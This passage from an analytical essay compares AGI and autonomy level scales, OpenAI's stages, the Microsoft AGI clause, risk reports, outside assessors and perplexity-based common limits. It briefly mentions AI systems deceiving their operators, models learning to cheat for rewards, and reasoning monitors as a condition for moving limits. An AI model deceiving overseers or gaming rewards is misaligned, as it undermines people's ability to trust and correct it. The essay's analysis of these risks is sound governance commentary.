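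*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 audit of AGI definitions, credits the grid with addressing generality explicitly but says it doesn't specify clearly enough how percentiles correspond to levels. It also says that the scale has no fixed procedure for revisions, and that the choice of tests and the certification of results remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the levels as a first step and says that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

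Another of the paper's principles is that a system reaches a level if it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone has released it. Morris and colleagues had a good reason, since legal or safety concerns can keep a capable system off the market. But the principle also lets a company claim a level for a model that nobody outside the company has tried.

The paper does little to promote Google. It places Google's chatbot Bard in the same cell as ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2, and leaves every higher cell in the general column empty. Google DeepMind is better represented in the narrow column, where it built three of the five examples at Levels 4 and 5, but those three (AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold) were obvious choices.

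### OpenAI's five stages

Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI wrote the company's scale and considered it a work in progress when it became public in July 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. They planned to share the levels with investors and others outside the company, and to collect feedback from employees, investors and the board.

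The table combines the definitions that Bloomberg and Axios reported.

| Stage | Name | Reported definition | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI that can hold a conversation | A type of product |
| 2 | Reasoners | Basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools | An ability |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user | A way of using AI |
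| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | A result |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organisation | An amount and variety of work |

Because the stages mix abilities with types of product, a system doesn't have to pass through them in order. Software that spends three days rebooking a traveller's cancelled flights acts as an agent, but it doesn't need doctorate-level problem-solving skills. Many delivery firms have never invented anything, so AI could do the work of such an organisation without being an innovator.

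The numbers still suggest a single route. Quartz called OpenAI one of the leaders in the race to human-level AI and "reportedly four steps away" from it. That assumes Level 5 is human-level AI, which OpenAI had not said. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) pointed out that the list never used the term AGI. Goldman suspected the vagueness might be deliberate. She thought being on the verge of Level 2 suited OpenAI because it showed the company "not lagging behind, but not leaping ahead unnecessarily".

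Goldman was guessing about motives. The plan to show the stages to investors is firmer evidence that OpenAI saw a commercial use for them, although investors would want to know how the work is going anyway.

### Claims from 2024 and 2025

Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported that Altman, speaking at a T-Mobile event in September 2024, said the model o1 was taking OpenAI from the first stage to the beginning of the second. He added that this would enable the third "relatively quickly". The newsletter The Rundown AI ran the headline "OpenAI o1 achieves Level 2", which left out that this was the beginning of the stage. Axios also reported that OpenAI had rated o1 a medium risk on its safety scorecard, so its readers saw a rating for progress alongside one for danger.

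In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that he was confident OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Fortune (2025) reports that some fans then took employees' teasers as a sign that the company had already built it, and that Altman told them to lower their expectations. That month he also told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and that some people would apply it to each of the five levels, according to the Substack newsletter enlightenedspectator. If he was right, reaching a given level can't settle whether a company has AGI.

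### When the word AGI carried money and rights

During this period, a declaration of AGI could have deprived Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, of its rights to OpenAI's later technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Under the company structure that Goldman quotes, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover an AGI system.

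OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. The charter's definition was too vague to settle such a dispute. According to press reports that Willison collects, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

A profit test depends on the market as well as the system. If two companies had equally capable systems, competition could push prices so low that neither passed, while a company without rivals might pass with a weaker system.

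In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Ticong, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*). Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

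The current terms date from 27 April 2026, and none of them depends on AGI. OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026) sets them out:

- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total. The payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
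- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.
- OpenAI may serve customers through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains its primary one, and products appear there first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

Willison concluded from the wording about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since said that the term "AGI" no longer triggers anything in a contract.

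While the clause linking Microsoft's rights to AGI was in force, OpenAI's statements about AGI were poor evidence of whether it cared about status. It might have stayed silent out of legal caution or claimed AGI as a negotiating tactic. Since April 2026, OpenAI's leaders have been able to announce AGI without affecting Microsoft's rights.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman used that freedom on 3 September 2026, at the press briefing for Astra. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), he told reporters, "I think it might be about this model," and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's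 AGI Eras Tour*). He also called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (IT之家, 2026) reported on 15 September that Brockman had repeated the claim in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z.

Two days before the briefing, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, using a written definition and test results. Brockman gave no comparable definition of AGI when he said it had arrived, and his claim did not commit the company to anything. No government had confirmed the claim. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American review Brockman cited is voluntary and doesn't clear models in advance, and that Europe has no check before release.

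Siegler, a technology commentator, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, called talk of an AGI era "a major marketing strategy designed to attract venture capital investment" (López de Mántaras, in *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*).

He argues that Astra works only on the form of language, with no connection to meaning and no thinking mind. That wouldn't disqualify it as AGI under Google DeepMind's definition or OpenAI's, because both depend on what a system can do. He also notes that Astra trails a Claude model on some measures of software development and its own predecessor on other tests, but a model can trail another and still outperform most people. He is more persuasive when he says that exceptional benchmark scores and spectacular demonstrations don't show that a system can outperform people at most economically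 valuable tasks.

López de Mántaras has no direct evidence of OpenAI's motive, and Brockman may believe what he said. Still, prestige explains this remark better than it explains the company's risk tiers. No safety framework required him to say it, and it didn't tell customers about any new ability or safeguard. Brockman didn't compare OpenAI with a rival, and an "era" can include every company, but he suggested that this one began with OpenAI's model.

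### Autonomy as a design choice

Autonomy scales grade how far a system works without a person. They are older than the self-driving car levels that inspired many recent scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

Morris and colleagues defined six levels of autonomy, separate from their AGI grid. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Levels 1 to 4 the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and then an expert that leads the work, and at Level 5 it is an agent working alone. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but the level people choose "need not be the maximum achievable". For example, someone learning to drive may want a car with no automation even when fully self-driving cars are common.

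Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* on this distinction. An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as browsing the web or running code, to carry out a request. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without its user, and they name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

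A single agent, whose model and tools never change, illustrates the autonomy levels. A user asks it to help them understand how generative AI has affected the American economy.

- At Level 1 the user plans the research and calls on the agent for things like search terms and summaries.
- At Level 2 they divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- At Level 3 the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
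- At Level 4 it asks only when it needs something like a password or approval for an important step.
- At Level 5 it produces the report alone. The user can watch or switch it off, but can't steer it.

A company could therefore raise this agent from Level 2 to Level 5 without making it more capable. Feng and colleagues stress that more autonomy doesn't simply mean a better agent, and they think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They put OpenAI's Operator, which uses a computer for its user, at Level 2 and say the "copilot" metaphor of products such as Microsoft Copilot suits Level 1, but neither placement is a criticism.

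"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue for an agent with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or setting changed. Each certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may operate. For a Level 3 certificate, for example, the developer would have to show that its agent goes no higher than Level 3, whereas a company seeking prestige would normally want to show that its agent reaches a high level.

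Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from ability, but the test they suggest makes an agent's level depend partly on its ability. Evaluators would first let an agent work alone and rate it Level 5 if it met a chosen pass mark on all the main tasks. If it failed, they would add more help in each round until it passed. If two agents had the same design but one was more skilled, the skilled agent might pass alone and earn Level 5, while the other might need a collaborator and earn Level 2. A vendor could then fairly advertise the higher level as a sign of quality.

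TrustX's framework uses the same five levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. The levels therefore work much more like risk tiers, and companies have less reason to seek a high level.

Vendors who advertise an agent by its level would also have to specify the scale. The table shows what the number 3 means on five scales. The last comes from *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which sets numerical conditions for each level.

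| Scale | Meaning of Level 3 |
|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | The system performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Autonomy levels of Morris and colleagues | The AI and a person collaborate as equals |
| OpenAI's five stages | The system can take actions for a user over several days |
| Autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues | The agent leads and consults its user |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | "Baby AGI" |

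Morris and colleagues call the AI the consultant at Level 2, while Feng and colleagues use the same word for the user at Level 3.

### The case for ladders

A shared set of levels can help people plan. Morris and colleagues expect economic disruption and job losses at Level 3, and think that most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, would emerge at Levels 4 and 5. A government could use this to prepare for unemployment before it had to deal with the extreme risks. If it thought of AGI as a single event, it might try to prepare for everything at once or put it all off.

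Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the DeepMind levels soon after they appeared. He hoped that people trying to define AGI in policy could refer to them, because they use a measurable baseline, rough human performance (Clark, 2023, *Import AI 348*). Anthropic competes with Google, so his praise suggests that a scale created by one company can serve as a common language without its rivals taking it as a boast.

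Ladders can also make forecasts checkable. In October 2025, Altman said it was plausible that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company announced in September that it had met the first goal. OpenAI described the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

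Anyone can compare that description with what OpenAI's systems do, and can check in March 2028 whether the second forecast came true, which wouldn't be possible with a forecast that AGI will come soon. But OpenAI set the goal and judged the result itself, and "intern-level" can be interpreted in many ways. The test would have been stricter if OpenAI had fixed a detailed definition in 2025 and let someone else decide whether it had succeeded.

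The public can follow a few levels more easily than dozens of benchmark scores. This is useful as long as reports of the levels include their qualifications. A reader who saw only the headline about o1 would have thought OpenAI had completed a step it said it was beginning.

### One ladder, one destination

AGI scales differ in what they measure and what they place at the top, so a system could move up one without moving up another. Google DeepMind's levels don't require physical skills, so a system could reach the highest one without being able to cook a meal. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) instead proposes five levels that end with all-purpose robots able to meet a wide range of people's daily needs. OpenAI's stages end with AI that can do the work of an organisation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer five levels that measure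 only generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they objected to DeepMind's division of systems into narrow and general. They grade systems by how many tasks they master and how varied those tasks are.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field shouldn't have a single goal. One of their objections is that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus, so people who talk about AGI assume they all want the same thing. Another is that choosing which tasks count looks technical but depends on the chooser's values. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) had already made the point about values in *Unsocial Intelligence*, which discusses definitions of AGI.

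They also describe a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt goals with too little scientific or social merit. Their example is chasing top scores on popular benchmarks, which brings reputation and money even when the scores poorly predict how a model performs in real use. Law schools responded to being ranked in much the same way.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues prefer that AI researchers pursue many specific goals and spread computing power more evenly among them. If researchers still want one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

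In reply to Morris and colleagues, they accept that the DeepMind paper separates disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and that standards like the driving levels could make the values behind a scale explicit. But they don't think better definitions go far enough. They argue that people often want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also argue that the words "intelligence" and "general" raise such high expectations that interested parties can use them to ask for more power and resources, however carefully researchers define them. Brockman's remarks support this last point, since he called AGI fuzzy and announced its arrival at the same briefing, nearly three years after DeepMind published its levels.

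The objection is weaker when people use a ladder only to measure. AlphaFold, which does one task, has a higher performance level than ChatGPT on DeepMind's grid, so general systems aren't the only ones that count as successes. A government that wants to know how capable AI is overall also couldn't learn this from a long list of separate goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't measure how much research the pursuit of AGI has displaced, so the size of the harm remains uncertain.

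Their criticism hardly applies to the levels of Feng and colleagues, which don't set an end goal. A developer can decide that Level 2 is right for its agent and keep it there as the underlying model improves.

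## Attempts to keep scales tied to their purpose

Feng and colleagues left an end goal out of their autonomy levels, which gives companies less to race towards. Other attempts to stop a scale from becoming a status ranking change what a grade contains or who awards it. Nobody appears to have tested any of these attempts on readers, so most of the evidence comes from how people used each one after its release.

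### Profiles instead of a single grade

A profile scores each of a system's abilities separately. If it works, it stops readers from treating a finding about one ability as a verdict on the whole system. It could also reduce the demand for unofficial grades. SAE bans levels such as 2.5, but carmakers still want to show that one Level 2 feature does more than another, and a profile would let them do so.

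*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. It profiles general intelligence across ten areas, each worth 10 points. The areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that groups narrow skills under broad abilities.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
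|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total ("AGI Score") | 27 | 57 |

This table shows that GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and no ability to retain anything new, which no single AGI level could convey. The list also makes it harder to change the definition to suit a product. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that psychologists fixed the ten areas in advance, so nobody can drop the ones where a system does badly without announcing a revision. The choice of tests and weights is still open to dispute.

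Hendrycks and colleagues weakened the remedy themselves by adding up the scores for the ten abilities and saying that a total of 100 per cent means AGI. Other researchers then repeated the totals. Even *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which objects to averaging the abilities, introduces the results as 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 58 per cent for GPT-5.

The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and nothing on storing memories. It would still get nine points for speed, though one may doubt that a system unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. Using the geometric mean (multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root) would prevent high scores from making up for a zero. GPT-5 and GPT-4 would then both score 0, whereas adding the scores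 puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI.

A later framework, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), also combines its grades into one number. It grades each ability 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives the single grade for sensing and movement as much weight as all the cognitive abilities together. The grades are ordinal, so under Stevens's rules nobody should average them.

Some specialists use the separate scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces them to two dimensions of ability and assigns vision and hearing to neither. Profiles help readers who have a reason to look at the parts, but do much less for readers of headlines. Leaving out the total might not help, since anyone can add up the ten scores, just as Sobry added up de Piles's scores for painters.

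### Written arguments instead of tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI are adopting written arguments, such as risk reports and safety cases, which have no short label that a journalist can quote without mentioning the safeguards. These arguments also suit cases where a company doesn't know whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the conclusion can include that uncertainty.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and its protections fit together, and assess the overall risk. The reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if those models add significantly to the risk from the public ones.

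Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, see another advantage in Risk Reports. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. A Risk Report removes much of that pressure because the company can call a risk high and still carry on. But they think a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and they don't expect the same effect from a report that finds unacceptable risk and then justifies a release.

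Outsiders can check little of a Risk Report, because Anthropic writes it and decides what to remove from the public version. The February policy requires an outside review of the redactions only if Anthropic considers them significant and the model is "highly capable". That roughly means the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect international security. More broadly, a third party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, and staff with regular clearance can read the unredacted reports, so many employees could notice a misleading one.

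In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say that a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a numerical limit. They are probably right, because a company that might miss a number can nearly always produce an argument, and two experts may disagree about whether the argument is good.

Written arguments don't stop companies from creating labels elsewhere, as Anthropic did with "Mythos-class".

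### Outside assessors

Someone other than the developer could assign or check the grade. An outsider has less reason to announce a flattering grade too early or to change a definition when a rival releases something. The older scales offer some support for this, since the BSL-4 label on an inspected laboratory is much better evidence of what the laboratory contains than the level a carmaker gives its own feature is of what that feature can do.

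In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

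Under the companies' published frameworks, their own leaders still decide which tier applies, so assessors can only criticise that decision. Assessors also work within an agreed scope, so one who reviews only a company's monitoring cannot tell readers whether its cybersecurity rating is right. A delay of a few weeks in publishing their findings can matter too, because most coverage of a tier appears on the day it is announced.

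Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who strongly suspected that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic included measurements of how well Anthropic's models predict text. Calvin stressed that he had no private information. If he was right, METR saw a measure of progress that was redacted from the public version.

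METR now has staff or agreements at both companies. If it applied one test to both, it would produce the direct comparison that their different thresholds have so far prevented. Regulators would find this useful, but it would also let the press rank the two companies. These arrangements are only weeks old, and there is no evidence yet of how they affect how people read tiers.

### Ranking companies on safety

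The Future of Life Institute accepts that people will rank AI companies and tries to get them to rank by safety, using an AI Safety Index it publishes twice a year. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas for the summer 2026 edition, and that Anthropic came first again, leading in five of the six. The institute has publicly criticised Anthropic, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the result.

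A company can rank first in the index without being safe, because first place only means that it scored higher than the others. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic scored highest and that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with existential threats.

Krishan nevertheless opens his article by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, to contrast this with its military work. The panel had criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. When asked about the strike, Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, and that even the alleged use would not have broken the company's rules because a person made the final decision. Someone who knew only that Anthropic ranked first would not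 know about the panel's criticism.

The index at least directs competition towards something useful, because it gives no credit for dangerous abilities. In that respect it fits the race to the top that Amodei describes.

The index also gives companies a new target. The institute compares companies directly, grades them and repeats the exercise every six months, which are three of the four operations that Brankovic and colleagues think turn a comparison into a contest. By Goodhart's law, the grades should become less reliable once companies work to improve them. If the experts reward published policies, for instance, a company could raise its grade by writing a longer policy without changing how it trains models. Some of this behaviour would still benefit the public, such as publishing test results, even if a company did it only to raise its grade.

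The index seems to have had little influence on the companies so far. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), apparently describing the same edition, reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Earlier editions had not prevented this, though the companies might have backed away further if nobody had been grading them.

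### Perplexity as a common limit

All four remedies leave companies with different thresholds, and OpenAI's leaders now want a shared one. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He suggested that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI better. One possible condition for crossing them is a successor to today's monitoring systems, which read a model's written reasoning.

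Altman and Brockman make the case more broadly eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since a limit that keeps moving restrains nobody unless the conditions for moving it are strict. Perplexity scores also don't compare models with people, so someone would have to decide how large a lead over people each score represents.

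A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next in a text. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4, so the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given the same tokens 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5.

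Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or loss. It is about 1.39 for the first model in the example and 0.92 for the second. Lower loss is better, so a maximum level of capability corresponds to a minimum loss.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main set of test texts and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms per token, the models' typical probability for the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 per cent. A reader could not tell from the scores alone that a few percentage points separate GPT-4 from a model that makes mathematical discoveries.

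Perplexity has advantages as the measure for a shared limit. It is harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "highly capable", and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that companies then use to teach the model to write code or solve scientific problems.

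极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is a score on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among companies not to train a model with a loss below 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz also observes from OpenAI's own chart that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so most of the progress between them must have come from later stages of training.

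*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares capability scores like these to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 therefore don't measure how much more capable o3 was. Kaplan's argument needs only the order, and few people would dispute that o3 was the better model.

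A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems because models can learn to cheat for rewards. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that downloadable models with the same perplexity improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best downloadable models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. That supports Kaplan's claim that the measure is incomplete, but a policy that halved the speed of AI progress would still be very strong.

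A company could also game the measure. Larsen and colleagues give the example of training an excellent model never to output the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to every Z in the test text, and a single Z would make its perplexity infinite, so the model would look useless by this measure. An auditor would notice this trick, but a company might find a subtler one, such as adding training data that makes the model worse at predicting the test texts but no worse at anything else.

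Companies can also get different scores without cheating, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity per token is 4. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity per token is 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, and it is, for example by counting per character. But both companies would have to trust whoever makes the correction.

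Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they note that Pachocki doesn't name one. They also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise companies would accumulate unused discoveries while waiting at the limit and then advance very quickly once it moved.

### Whether a ceiling would show who leads

A common limit would provide a single number for comparing all AI companies, which their risk tiers do not. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but says the need for shared safety measures outweighs this concern.

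The first reactions were partly about status but mostly about openness. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and others to release their scores, and quoted the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for publishing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic released its scores twelve days after Pachocki's post. This looks like the race to the top that Amodei hopes for, in which one company discloses something useful and a rival follows. Kaplan put the two companies' results in separate charts, which makes it a little harder to read them as a race.

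A ceiling would probably work differently from a tier, because an agreed limit makes being first less valuable than it is on an open-ended scale. Suppose companies agree on a limit of 0.70, and company A reaches it in March and company B in September. A can still advertise for six months that it is the only developer at the limit, but it loses its lead on this measure when B catches up, because neither company can go further.

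The effect of the next limit would depend on who has to meet the condition for moving to it. If each company had to prove that its own safeguards worked, the first to succeed could move ahead alone, and companies would compete over safety research. That competition would be good if the proof were hard to fake. If the condition were a discovery that the whole field could use, such as a better way of monitoring models, all companies could move at the same time.

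The desire for prestige might discourage some cheating, but not for long. A company that secretly worsened its model's perplexity to stay within the limit would also be publishing a number that made the model look weak to investors. But it could easily advertise the model's benchmark scores to them instead.

An auditor could avoid publishing a ranking by measuring every model privately and announcing only whether each company was within the limit. But the public would lose access to the loss curves, which Larsen and colleagues used to show that OpenAI's progress had accelerated sharply over the past year.
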